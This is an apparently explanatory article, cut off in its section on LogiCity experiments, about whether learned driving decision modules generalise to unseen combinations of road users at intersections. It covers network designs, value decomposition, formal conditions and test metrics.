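# How Learned Driving Rules Carry Over to Unseen Combinations of Road Users

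## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Self-driving vehicles learn how to behave around other traffic from recorded driving, simulator practice, or both. No training set contains every mixture of traffic a vehicle will meet, so its behaviour in a new mixture depends on what it learned from the old ones. Compositional generalisation means acting correctly on new combinations of familiar parts.

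*LogiCity* (2024), which introduced a simulated city for testing logical reasoning, contains a small example. In training, the vehicle meets a pedestrian together with either an ambulance or a police car. In the test, it meets an ambulance together with a police car, a pairing that did not occur in training.

A human driver who stops for ambulances will stop for the one in the test, whoever else is nearby. It is less clear that a learned system would, because both training scenes also included a pedestrian. If stopping was right in both scenes, the rules "stop near an emergency vehicle" and "stop near a pedestrian" fit them equally well. The test has no pedestrian, so a vehicle that had learned the pedestrian rule would drive on.

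The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose decisions are being tested. A road user is any other vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian near it. A combination is the set of road users present at once, with their kinds, numbers, positions and movements. A combination is unseen if it never appeared in training but each of its road users did.

### What a decision module does

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides a conventional driving system into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data. Perception identifies objects in the data, such as a cyclist ahead or a van on the left. Prediction estimates where those objects will go over the next few seconds. In planning, the decision module, or planner, chooses how the ego vehicle will respond, and control converts that choice into steering,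 throttle and brake.

In *LogiCity*, the module receives only true-or-false facts about the road users in view, such as "Y is an ambulance" and "Y is close", and returns one of four actions (slow, normal, fast or stop). Planners for more realistic simulators get a fuller description. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) represents each object as a box with a speed, encoded according to its class, and adds stop signs, traffic lights, the route and the road geometry. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists steering and throttle commands as outputs, along with whole trajectories, which are the positions the ego vehicle should pass through over the next few seconds.

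PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner, which means the simulator gives it the true position of every road user. If a vehicle hits an ambulance that its cameras missed, the crash does not show whether the vehicle had learned to yield to ambulances. A privileged planner always receives the ambulance's position, so a failure to yield cannot be a perception error.

Good results on predicting traffic are weak evidence that a planner will yield to it. Prediction is easy to confuse with planning because a driver who foresees a pedestrian crossing seems more likely to stop. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several planners the true future movements of the surrounding traffic in place of the planners' own forecasts, and the planners did not drive better. At one intersection, a planner with perfect forecasts hit a crossing pedestrian whom it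 had avoided when using its own inaccurate ones.

The oldest way to build the module is to write its rules by hand. Many simulators drive the other cars with one such rule, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) acknowledges that hand-written rules can ensure safety but finds them inflexible in new situations. Their flexibility depends on their form. A first-order rule contains variables, as in "stop if some Y is close and Y is an ambulance", so it applies to any road users that fit it, whatever others are present. Neuro-symbolic methods try to learn behaviour that applies as broadly by combining a neural network with explicit logical rules or with a network structure modelled on them.

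Imitation learning trains the module to copy recorded or expert driving. Its known weakness is that the recordings show situations good drivers get into, so a small error may put the module in a situation they rarely contain, where it makes a larger error. Guan and colleagues describe how such errors compound into collisions. Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward, such as points for progress and a deduction for each collision. The learner practices recovering from its own mistakes, but only in the traffic that the simulator produces, and how well it learns to drive depends on how well the reward describes good driving. In self-play, a variant of reinforcement learning, copies of the same learner drive all the vehicles.

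Some developers drop the separate module. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this end-to-end design, in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering angles and acceleration. Engineers can train such a network by imitation, reinforcement or both. But when it fails to give way to an ambulance, it is hard to tell whether it failed to detect the ambulance or detected it but produced the wrong response.

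Deployed systems do not fit these categories neatly. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, but argues that the usual contrast with Waymo, the robotaxi operator, is exaggerated. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one part turns sensor data into objects and learned features, a second predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate layer checks those trajectories before the vehicle follows them. If such a vehicle yields correctly in a new combination of road users, an outside observer cannot tell whether its network generalised or the checking layer caught a bad plan.

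### Five kinds of novelty

"Generalisation" covers a lot in this field. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, names new road geometry, unseen traffic patterns and unfamiliar behaviour together as causes of brittle planning. At least five things can be new about a test scene:

| What is new | Training contains | The test contains |
|---|---|---|
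| Combination | an ambulance with a pedestrian, a police car with a pedestrian | an ambulance with a police car |
| Number | at most three road users at once | six at once |
| Kind | pedestrians crossing the road | a deer crossing the road |
| Behaviour | pedestrians crossing the road | a pedestrian walking along the lane |
| Road layout | four-arm intersections | a roundabout |

Only a new combination of familiar road users tests compositional generalisation in the strict sense used here. Other tests provide related evidence and can show how brittle a module is, but a failure on a deer may only mean that the module has no useful description of a deer. A planner like PlanT 2.0, which encodes each object by its class, already has an encoding for every road user in a new combination but may have none for a new kind of animal.

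*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained driving systems with 20 other vehicles and tested them with 40. All of them got worse, and the best system's success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.33. But dense traffic is harder even for a system trained in it, so without a comparison system trained with 40 vehicles, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from the unfamiliar number of vehicles.

Other fields have drawn the same distinctions under other names. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "combinatorial interpolation" for tests in which each factor takes a familiar value but the values have never occurred together, and "extrapolation" for values outside the training range. It also separates systematicity (recombining known parts) from productivity (coping with more parts than before). The survey observes that generalising is harder if two factors never vary together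 in training, because the learner then has no evidence that they can. This applies directly to the ambulance. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) draws a similar distinction in recorded traffic. Its "closed-world" test combines familiar contexts that never occurred together, while its "open-world" test includes at least one new context.

Lists of corner cases, the rare and difficult situations in driving, are less helpful. The list in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) has entries for known objects in an unseen quantity and for a known object in an unusual place, but none for new combinations of known objects in ordinary numbers and places. The ambulance with the police car would have to go under "novel scenario", which also covers many other situations.

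Researchers also distinguish in-distribution test cases, which come from the same range of situations as the training data, from out-of-distribution cases, which come from outside that range. An unseen combination can be either. A random sample of ordinary traffic will contain some combinations that happened not to appear in training, and those are in-distribution. The test is more demanding when experimenters deliberately keep a combination, or a whole family of them, out of training.

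### Why training cannot cover every combination

Take eight kinds of road user (say car, truck, bus, motorcycle, ambulance, police car, cyclist and pedestrian) and allow at most five at once. Ignore everything except how many of each kind are present. Picture five places, each of which holds one of the eight kinds or stays empty. That gives nine options per place, and the order of the places does not matter, so the number of different scenes is the number of ways to pick five items from nine options with repetition:

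C(9 + 5 − 1, 5) = C(13, 5) = 1,287

The total counts the empty scene. At ten seconds a scene, a single simulator could play all of them in under four hours.

If each road user can also enter the intersection from any of four arms and turn left, go straight or turn right, the eight kinds become 8 × 4 × 3 = 96. The same formula then gives C(101, 5) = 79,208,745 combinations, which would take the single simulator 25 years. A large company could spread that work over many machines, but adding three possible distances from the intersection and three possible speeds raises the 96 kinds to 864 and the count to more than four trillion.

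These figures rest on heavy simplifications, some of which make them too high and others too low. The count treats pedestrians as if they turned like cars, and it includes scenes that would almost never occur, such as five buses arriving from one arm. It leaves out traffic signals, weather and the ego vehicle's own route. It also gives every combination the same weight, although in real traffic a few occur very often and most of the others rarely or never do.

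The more important reservation is that many scenes call for the same decision. Of the 1,287 scenes in the simple count, 495 contain at least one ambulance. A module that has learned to stop for a nearby ambulance, whoever else is present, will respond correctly in all 495 unless some other rule overrides this one. A module that memorises scenes needs all 495 in its training data. (Testers can also reduce their work by covering every pair of road users instead of every whole combination.) The count therefore rules out memorising as a strategy, but it does not show that generalising is hard.

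Driving more miles does not remove the problem. Waymo has more driverless mileage to learn from than almost anyone, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) still calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* makes a similar point about hand-written rules, since driving scenarios are effectively unlimited and engineers can spend years adding rules for rare ones.

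### Tests and scores

In an open-loop test, researchers feed a recording to the module and compare its output with what the recorded driver did. The module's choices don't affect the recorded events. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. In a closed-loop test, the module drives, usually in a simulator, and its choices affect what happens next.

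Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results for yielding. For example, the driver in a recording may wait for an ambulance where the module being tested would creep forward a few centimetres at every step. An open-loop test resets the module to the recorded position each time, so it finds only small errors. In a closed-loop test, the movements add up and the vehicle ends in the ambulance's path. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction or recovery. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that traditional open-loop measures, which use the distance between planned and recorded positions, have no reliable correlation with closed-loop results. Newer open-loop measures that account for safety produced rankings similar to those from closed-loop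 tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the comparison covered only eight systems.

Closed-loop tests also differ from one another. Distelzweig and colleagues describe two settings in nuPlan, a test framework built on recorded traffic. In the non-reactive setting, all other road users follow their recorded paths, even through the ego vehicle. In the reactive setting, IDM drives the other cars, but pedestrians still follow the recording, so in both settings they never hesitate or step back in response to the ego vehicle.

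The generalisation gap is the score on familiar cases minus the score on new ones. If a module yields correctly in 80% of familiar scenes and 60% of new ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. Some researchers, including Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) in *Fail2Drive*, report it as a relative drop, which here would be 25%. Either figure should be reported with the raw test score, because a system that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, as the survey of zero-shot generalisation points out. The familiar and new cases also have to be equally difficult, or the gap will reflect their difference in difficulty. Gerstenecker and colleagues raise the more basic problem that benchmarks in CARLA, the simulator used in most closed-loop research, typically test systems on the scenarios they trained on. A high score on such a benchmark may reflect memory.

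Success rate is the share of test runs that the vehicle completes properly, which *VectorWorld* (2026) defines as following the route within the time limit without colliding or straying too far. Collision rate is the share of runs with at least one collision. Neither is enough alone, since a vehicle that never moves has a collision rate of zero. Researchers may count rule violations separately or include them in a combined score, such as the Driving Score common in CARLA tests. *WZPlanner* (2026) defines that score as the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor between 0 and 1 for infractions. Very different driving can earn the same Driving Score. A vehicle that finishes the route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 60, and so does one that drives 60% of the route without an infraction and then stops for good. In *WZPlanner*'s comparison, the system with the highest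 Driving Score did not have the highest success rate.

None of these scores measures yielding directly. A vehicle can cut in front of an ambulance and still finish its run without a collision because the ambulance braked. A count of how often the vehicle broke a yielding rule is more useful for judging that rule than any of the combined scores.

### Why intersections

On an open road, a vehicle mostly has to keep its distance from the car ahead, which the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) handles with one formula. At an intersection, paths cross and someone has to go first. Without traffic signals, the right choice depends on who else is there, where they came from and where they are going, so a change in the combination can change the correct action. Timing matters too. In *LogiCity*, a vehicle that arrives after the others must wait, but if it speeds up and arrives first, the others yield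 to it.

Intersections are also convenient for experiments because their arms and movements are few enough to list. An experimenter can choose exactly which combinations to hold out, and can rerun the same site with heavier traffic or a different turn. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) scored left turns, right turns and straight crossings separately at an intersection without signals, at four traffic densities. With no other traffic, all three succeeded every time. At the highest density, right turns succeeded in 99% of runs, but left turns, which have to cross oncoming traffic, succeeded in 90%.

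## Theory: when a yielding rule settles cases it was not learned on

Suppose a vehicle has learned to stop at an intersection whenever another road user is in it. In the notation of *LogiCity*, that rule could read:

Stop(X) :- AtIntersection(X), InIntersection(Y)

The left side of the rule holds whenever at least one Y satisfies everything on the right. Because the rule is first-order, it gives the same answer for one cyclist and for six buses, in whatever order a computer lists them. Adding a road user can change "go" to "stop" but not the reverse.

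A neural network can match this rule in every training scene and still compute something quite different. Whether it does depends largely on how it encodes the scene.

### A separate lesson for each slot

The simplest design gives the network a fixed list. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, tried a list with 15 slots, one for the ego vehicle and 14 for other cars. Each slot holds seven numbers for position, velocity, heading and whether the slot is occupied, and an empty slot holds zeros. The network's first layer multiplies each slot by that slot's own weights and adds the results:

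h = W₀x₀ + W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₁₄x₁₄

Suppose the training scenes never contain more than two other cars. Slot 3 is then always zero. Each training step changes W₃ by an amount proportional to x₃, so W₃ keeps its random starting values. When a third car appears, the network applies these untrained weights to that car's position and speed, however well it handles the first two.

Shuffling the cars among the slots during training helps because every slot then gets some training. But 14 cars can be arranged in about 87 billion different orders, and the network has to learn from examples that the order is irrelevant.

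Leurent and Mercat compared this design with two others at a simulated four-way intersection, where the ego vehicle had to turn left. All three networks had about 30,000 weights, and each result is an average over 120 training runs. The fixed-list network, which learned to accelerate and crashed often, did worst. A network that read the scene as a grid of two-metre squares learned to brake, but waited until the intersection was completely clear. The best one used attention (explained below) and learned to take gaps between cars.

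The experiment held out no combinations, so it shows that the fixed list is hard to learn from, which is a slightly different problem from failing on new scenes. It also shows that ignoring the order is not enough, because the grid ignores it too.

### One function for every road user

Deep Sets is a network design that processes every item in a set with the same function and adds up the outputs. Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, applied it to surrounding traffic:

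Ψ(X) = ρ( Σⱼ φ(xⱼ) )

Here xⱼ describes road user j, φ is the shared network and ρ is a second network that takes the total as input. The stopping rule fits this form if φ returns 1 for a road user in the intersection and 0 for any other, and ρ returns "stop" when the total is at least 1. Whatever φ learns from one car then applies to every car, wherever it appears in the list.

The weak point is ρ. If the training cases never had more than three road users in the intersection, ρ was trained only on totals from 0 to 3, and nothing in the design forces it to treat 6 like 3. Taking the largest output instead of the sum avoids this problem, since the result never exceeds 1, but it loses the count, which some decisions need.

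Huegle and colleagues directly tested larger numbers of vehicles, though for lane changes on a simulated highway. They trained each network twice, once on all scenes and once only on scenes with at most six vehicles nearby. The scores below are higher when the car drives closer to its desired speed.

| Vehicles on the track | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets, all scenes | 215.5 | 177.0 | 143.9 | 126.7 |
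| Deep Sets, at most six nearby | 213.9 | 171.5 | 136.1 | 117.1 |
| Fixed slots, all scenes | 201.6 | 163.2 | 134.5 | 121.2 |
| Fixed slots, at most six nearby | 187.3 | 148.3 | 120.8 | 113.4 |

With 30 vehicles on the track, the restriction lowered the score of Deep Sets by less than 1% and that of the fixed slots by 7%. But the sensors covered only 160 metres of the kilometre-long track, so about five vehicles were in range on average, and the restricted training already covered scenes of that size. With 90 vehicles, around 14 were in range on average, and the scores fell by 7.6% for Deep Sets and 6.4% for the fixed slots. Deep Sets still scored higher, but by less than the spread between training runs. The shared function therefore made better use of limited data, but it did not clearly handle large numbers of vehicles better. A separate safety module prevented collisions throughout, so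 the scores are weak evidence about yielding.

Attention also applies one function to all road users, and then weights the outputs. In Leurent and Mercat's version, the network computes a relevance score for each vehicle from that vehicle's features and the ego vehicle's own. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The result is the weighted sum of the vehicles' encoded features. In the experiment, the weight given to a vehicle tended to rise as the vehicle came closer, and dropped when a car turned in a direction that removed the conflict.

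Because the weights must add up to 1, irrelevant vehicles can reduce the weight on a relevant one. If a crossing ambulance has exp(score) = 9 and every other vehicle has 1, the ambulance gets 9/10 of the weight when there is one other vehicle, but only 9/18, or half, when there are nine. If the later layers learned to brake only when the ambulance's signal was strong, nine harmless cars could keep the car from braking. Training in dense traffic can correct this by teaching the network to give ambulances much higher scores, but light traffic alone doesn't require such high scores.

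Graph networks also share a function across pairs of road users. Each road user is a node, which the network updates with the sum of messages from the others. The same function computes every message from the two road users involved. The network can therefore represent "the van is waiting for the cyclist" in a form that works for any van and any cyclist. Neural Logic Machines, a network design modelled on logical rules, share functions across objects and pairs in a similar way. Neither design guarantees that training will find a general rule.

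Designers also have to decide how many kinds of road user should share one network φ. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses a separate φ for each kind of object and adds the outputs together. An ambulance then gets the same encoding whoever else is present, but most of what the ambulance network learns is not shared with the police car network.

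Wang, Devin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Object-Centric Policies for Autonomous Driving*, compared adding object features together with listing them in order of importance, keeping only the five most important objects in both cases. On dash-cam recordings, adding predicted the human driver's actions slightly better when the networks had 5% of the training data, while listing did better with all of it. They suggest that a list may allow finer decisions about several objects at once, which supports giving each object its own slot when data is plentiful. Keeping only five objects is risky, though, because a crossing ambulance that the network ranks sixth has no effect on the decision.

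### A value for each road user

Another approach is to solve the problem for one road user at a time and combine the answers. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, call this utility decomposition. In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) is the total reward that the vehicle can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The method first learns a value Qᵢ as if road user i were the only one present. It then approximates the value for the full scene by a sum or a minimum:

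Q(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

Q(s, a) ≈ minᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

The vehicle takes the action with the highest combined value. Both formulas accept any number of road users, and what the vehicle learns from one pedestrian applies to all of them.

But the two formulas can disagree. Suppose a successful crossing is worth up to 1 and a collision −1. One pedestrian is near enough to create a collision risk of about 13%, and five more are far away.

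| Action | Near pedestrian | Each distant pedestrian | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.65 | 0.90 | 5.15 | 0.65 |
| Wait | 0.85 | 0.85 | 5.10 | 0.85 |

When only the near pedestrian is present, both formulas give "wait". When the five distant pedestrians are added, the sum gives "go", because each of them contributes a small preference for saving time. The minimum still gives "wait" because, like "some Y" in the logical rule, it requires only one dangerous road user.

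Neither formula is exact, so Bouton and colleagues add a correction δ, a neural network that they train on full scenes:

Q(s, a) ≈ Q_combined(s, a) + δ(s, a)

They tested this at a simulated crosswalk with up to ten pedestrians and an obstacle that hid part of the road. Every method got a million training samples. For each one they report the fastest version that had no collisions in 1,000 runs:

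| Method | Average time to cross | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| One network for the whole scene | 10.70 s | – |

The single-pedestrian lessons therefore worked better than training on full scenes from the start, at least with this much training. No collisions in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. The setting also favoured decomposition, because the simulated pedestrians did not react to the car and their random movements did not depend on one another. The correction network, which handles the part of the answer that depends on the combination of pedestrians, reads them from a fixed list of ten slots.

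### The gap that never opens

Decomposition has a deeper problem than the choice between a sum and a minimum. Each Qᵢ includes the reward from acting well later, where "well" means well for road user i alone. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, show that this makes the combined value too high whenever the separate problems call for different actions. In symbols,

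Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a)

On the left side, each road user has its own best action. The vehicle can take only one action, so it can achieve only the right side. The same inequality holds with a minimum in place of the sum.

Their simplest example has two goals, each worth 1, and reaching either one ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, going to a goal now is worth 1. Staying put is worth 0.99 for each goal, because each goal's value is calculated as if the vehicle will go there next. The two values add up to 1.98, which is more than 1, so the vehicle stays put forever.

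Something similar can happen at an intersection. Suppose a long bus needs 4 seconds to cross two streams of traffic and blocks both the whole time. The near stream is clear from 0 to 5 seconds and the far stream from 3 to 8 seconds. The bus could cross either stream alone in its 5-second gap, but both streams are clear together only from 3 to 5 seconds, which gives the bus 2 of the 4 seconds it needs.

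| Way of combining | Near stream | Far stream | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that each has a gap of 4 s | yes | yes | cross (wrong) |
| Find start times that suit both | 0 to 1 s | 3 to 4 s | none exists (right) |
| Measure the time when both are clear | 0 to 5 s | 3 to 8 s | 2 s, too short (right) |

The check has to compare the streams for the same start time before it picks the best one. Picking the best time for each stream and comparing afterwards gives the wrong answer. (The geometry matters too. A short car that is in the near lane for the first 2 seconds and in the far lane for the last 2 could safely start at any time between 1 and 3 seconds.)

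The minimum of the learned values is correct for "go now", because at every moment going would cause a collision with at least one stream, but it is too high for "wait". Suppose the traffic pattern repeats every 10 seconds, and the bus could turn right at any time and take a 30-second detour. With a reward of 1 for arriving and a discount of 0.99 per second, the detour is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74. A bus facing only one of the streams would be across within 13 seconds, so each learned value for waiting is at least 0.99¹³ = 0.88. Waiting therefore scores higher than the detour under both the minimum and the sum. The bus waits forever because the streams never leave a gap at the same time, so its true value for waiting is zero.

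The correction term can learn this if training includes such traffic. Another remedy is to change how the separate values learn. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how Russell and Zimdars updated each value using the action that the combined system would choose next, instead of the action that best suits one part. Laroche and colleagues develop a similar method and show that it reaches the best overall solution if every separate value takes in the full scene. But such a value is no longer specific to one road user, and it has to generalise to new combinations like any other network.

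### When correct answers for each pair are not enough

In much of continental Europe, a driver at a crossing without signs or lights gives way to traffic from the right. This rule is about pairs of cars. Suppose cars arrive together from the south, east and north, and all want to go straight. The car from the south has the eastern arm on its right, so it waits for the car from the east, which waits for the car from the north. The car from the north has the empty western arm on its right, so it goes first, followed by the car from the east and then the car from the south.

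If a fourth car arrives from the west, the northern car has to wait for the western car, which has to wait for the southern car, so all four wait for one another. A decision module could handle every scene with up to three cars perfectly and still leave its car standing when it applies the same rule to four. Generalising the pairwise rule better would not help, because the rule does not determine which of the four cars goes first.

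Human drivers settle among themselves who goes first. Section 11 of Germany's road traffic regulations (the StVO) requires drivers to give up their priority when the traffic situation demands it, but others may rely on this only after reaching an understanding with the driver who gives way. That may take a wave of the hand, which a description listing only positions and speeds leaves out. *LogiCity* gives each road user a right-of-way priority number, which real cars lack. If a rule follows these numbers and no two are equal, every group has a highest-ranked member, so its members cannot all yield to one another in a circle.

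A different failure, which does not affect privileged planners, occurs when one road user hides another. A vehicle may correctly stop for a cyclist and drive past a parked lorry, then hit a cyclist who was behind one. The rule "stop if some Y is in the intersection" was right, but the hidden cyclist was missing from the list of possible Ys.

Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, handled hidden traffic by always assuming one more car and one more pedestrian than the vehicle could see. Five networks with memory estimated whether a hidden road user was really there. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) adds possible hidden cars to the scene as "ghost" vehicles and processes them with a separate encoder. In Bouton and colleagues' simulation, only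 fixed obstacles such as buildings blocked the view. A moving bus is harder because what it hides depends on its position, so what the vehicle can see depends on the combination of road users.

Road users also affect each other's behavior. A car approaching from the left is a reason to wait, unless it is about to stop for a pedestrian. With a value learned from that car alone, the ego vehicle will wait when it could go. These interactions can also create danger, as when an ambulance causes a car to pull over into the ego vehicle's path.

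For this reason, Bouton and colleagues in 2019 trained their system on larger scenes than in the crosswalk study. Each scene had one car and one pedestrian at a T-shaped intersection, and the car would yield to the pedestrian. In a busier scene, the system evaluates every pairing of a car with a pedestrian and uses the lowest value. Four cars and three pedestrians give 12 pairings. It also estimates each action's probability of success and rules out any action whose probability is below a threshold.

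In tests with a steady flow of cars and pedestrians, which the training scenes never contained, this system crossed about twice as fast as one using hand-written rules and had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. This is good evidence that lessons from small scenes can carry over to larger ones. However, the test traffic followed the same behaviour model as the training traffic, and the method does not represent how cars react to each other.

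The minimum is also a poor estimate of the risk in a crowd. If five independent pairings each have a 95% chance of ending safely, the minimum is 95%, but the chance that all five end safely is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Bouton and colleagues warn of the opposite error, too much caution in crowds. The minimum can understate the risk when dangers add up, and overstate it when one road user removes the danger posed by another.

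### Formal conditions

Some researchers have tried to prove when a model that fits its training data must also be right about new combinations. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

f(z) = C( φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K) )

Each part z_k goes through its own function φ_k, and C combines the results. Their example is a picture of two shapes, where the φs draw the shapes and C places one on top of the other. They prove that a model which uses the same C and matches f exactly on the training data also matches f on all new combinations of familiar parts, under four assumptions:

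- The functions are smooth, and C does not change abruptly.
- Every version of every part in the test also appears somewhere in training.
- The training scenes vary enough to reveal the full contribution of each part.
- The model's φs agree with the true ones at one starting point.

An experiment with the two shapes supports the theorem. In every training picture, one of the shapes was close to a standard form. An ordinary network reproduced familiar pictures well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but over all combinations it did worse than always giving the average picture (R² = −0.50). A network with the right C scored 0.96 on familiar pictures and 0.95 overall. Narrowing the training data so that part of the rear shape always stayed hidden lowered the overall score to 0.59. A version that broke the third assumption in another way still reached 0.98, so the conditions are sufficient but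 not necessary.

Traffic fits these assumptions poorly. The theorem assumes that the model already has the correct C, but in driving, C is how the demands of several road users combine into one decision, which is most of what the vehicle needs to learn. The number of parts is fixed at K, so a sixth car is covered only if the model already has a sixth slot and has seen cars in it. Wiedemer and colleagues note that using the same φ for all parts would greatly reduce the training data required. Smoothness is doubtful because a few centimetres can separate a safe crossing from a collision. The proof also requires a perfect fit to the training data and gives no bound on the error if the fit is only good.

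To see what the third assumption implies for yielding, suppose C is the minimum of the separate values. (The minimum is not smooth where two values are equal, so the theorem does not strictly apply.) A small change in the ambulance's value then affects the result only if that value is the lowest in the scene. If every training scene with an ambulance also contains a pedestrian in more danger, and so with a lower value, a model cannot learn the ambulance's value from those scenes, however many there are. How often the ambulance determines what the vehicle should do therefore matters more than how often it appears in the training set.

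*Learning by Analogy* (2025) proves that generalising to a new combination is safe, even with interactions, if each variable's direct influences stay within the range they had in some training combination. Different variables can rely on different training scenes. So if the ambulance and the police car both behave as they did before, the old scenes may be enough. But if the police car slows down for the ambulance, the guarantee no longer applies, because the police car's speed now depends on something that no training scene contained.

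*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which is about language models, adds the condition that when several familiar parts constrain the same choice, some option must satisfy all the constraints at once. The four-car tie violates this condition because the choice is which car goes first, and every option breaks one of the constraints.

These theorems describe what is possible with the right structure. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, ask what ordinary training tends to produce. They study kernel models, a class of statistical models that approximates some neural networks and is easier to analyse. For a scene with two parts, such a model can fit any training data, because it can store a separate value for each pair:

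f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

For a pair that was absent from training, the last term is zero, so the model can only add up the values of the parts. This works for "stop if either of them is an ambulance", because one high value is enough to pass the threshold for stopping. It fails for the bus. If danger is scored as 0 or 1, it is 0 with no traffic, with only the near stream, and with only the far stream. Adding these values gives 0 for both streams together, but the correct answer is 1. Adding also fails for the car that stops for a pedestrian, where it makes the model too cautious.

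Lippl and Stachenfeld find that adding can go wrong in two ways even when it is the right approach. In one, the model stores part of the answer in f₁₂, and that part is missing for a new pair. In one of their examples, this shrinks every answer for a new pair to two-thirds of its correct size. A vehicle that should stop at a score of 1 or more would then drive on when the true score is 1.2, because the model returns 0.8. Training on a wider range of combinations reduces this shrinkage.

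The other problem is the shortcut. In one task, a context signal determined which of two features mattered, much as a road sign can determine which of two approaching cars has priority. In the hardest version, the context alone could predict two-thirds of the training answers. Depending on details such as the depth of the network, some models relied on it and got every new combination wrong, while others got every one right. When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained standard image networks on picture versions of the tasks, they found the same shrinking and shortcut, with accuracy on the hardest version below chance. The vehicle that learns "stop near a pedestrian" from scenes with ambulances would be making this kind of mistake. None of the tasks involved driving, and Lippl and Stachenfeld note that other learning methods might escape these limits.

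Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under standard training, a network can generalise to all combinations only if its internal representation is a sum of separate components, one for each concept, with the components for different concepts at right angles. Large image models have this structure only in part, and those with more of it did better on new combinations. Developers could check a driving network for this structure before testing it in traffic, but a vehicle whose network has it could still wait for the wrong one when it meets an ambulance and a police car.

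One can also prove results about traffic directly by designing the rule by hand instead of learning it. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) sort everything a vehicle can meet into three types of situation (following a road, merging and crossing) and design a driving policy for each. They argue that the critical cases involve only the ego vehicle, one oncoming vehicle and one vehicle ahead. They then prove that the whole journey is safe if each policy is safe in its own type of situation and the transitions between situations meet certain timing conditions.

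This covers any number of combinations without training on any of them, provided that a separate module perceives the surroundings correctly and other road users obey the traffic rules. The crossings must also have lights or signs, which excludes the four cars waiting for one another.

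## Experiments that hold out combinations in a simulated city

*LogiCity* comes closest to testing directly whether a learned yielding rule carries over to new combinations. Each learner trains in a city with one set of road users and then drives in cities with other sets, under the same traffic rules. If it has learned the rules, it should drive about as well in the new cities.

The experiments date from 2024 and used small networks, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current systems could do. The scores are more useful for comparing learning methods, because most of the methods received the same facts and all faced the same rules.

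### How the city works

The city is a grid of roads, pavements, crossings and buildings. Every road user follows a fixed route from its start to its goal, so it doesn't steer. At each step it chooses one of four actions: slow, normal, fast or stop.

The simulator describes each scene with predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of particular road users. Eleven predicates describe a single road user, covering its kind (such as car, ambulance or pedestrian), traits such as "old" or "reckless", and whether it is at an intersection or in it. Another six describe pairs, such as whether X is close to Y, is to the left of Y, or has priority over Y.

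The full set of rules has 13 entries, and two of them cover ordinary yielding at intersections. In the notation used earlier, they are:

Stop(X) :- AtIntersection(X), InIntersection(Y), not Ambulance(X), not Old(X)

Stop(X) :- AtIntersection(X), AtIntersection(Y), HigherPriority(Y, X), not Ambulance(X), not Old(X)

The first rule requires a road user at an intersection to stop if anyone is in the intersection. The second requires it to stop if someone else at the intersection has higher priority. Both rules exempt ambulances and old pedestrians.

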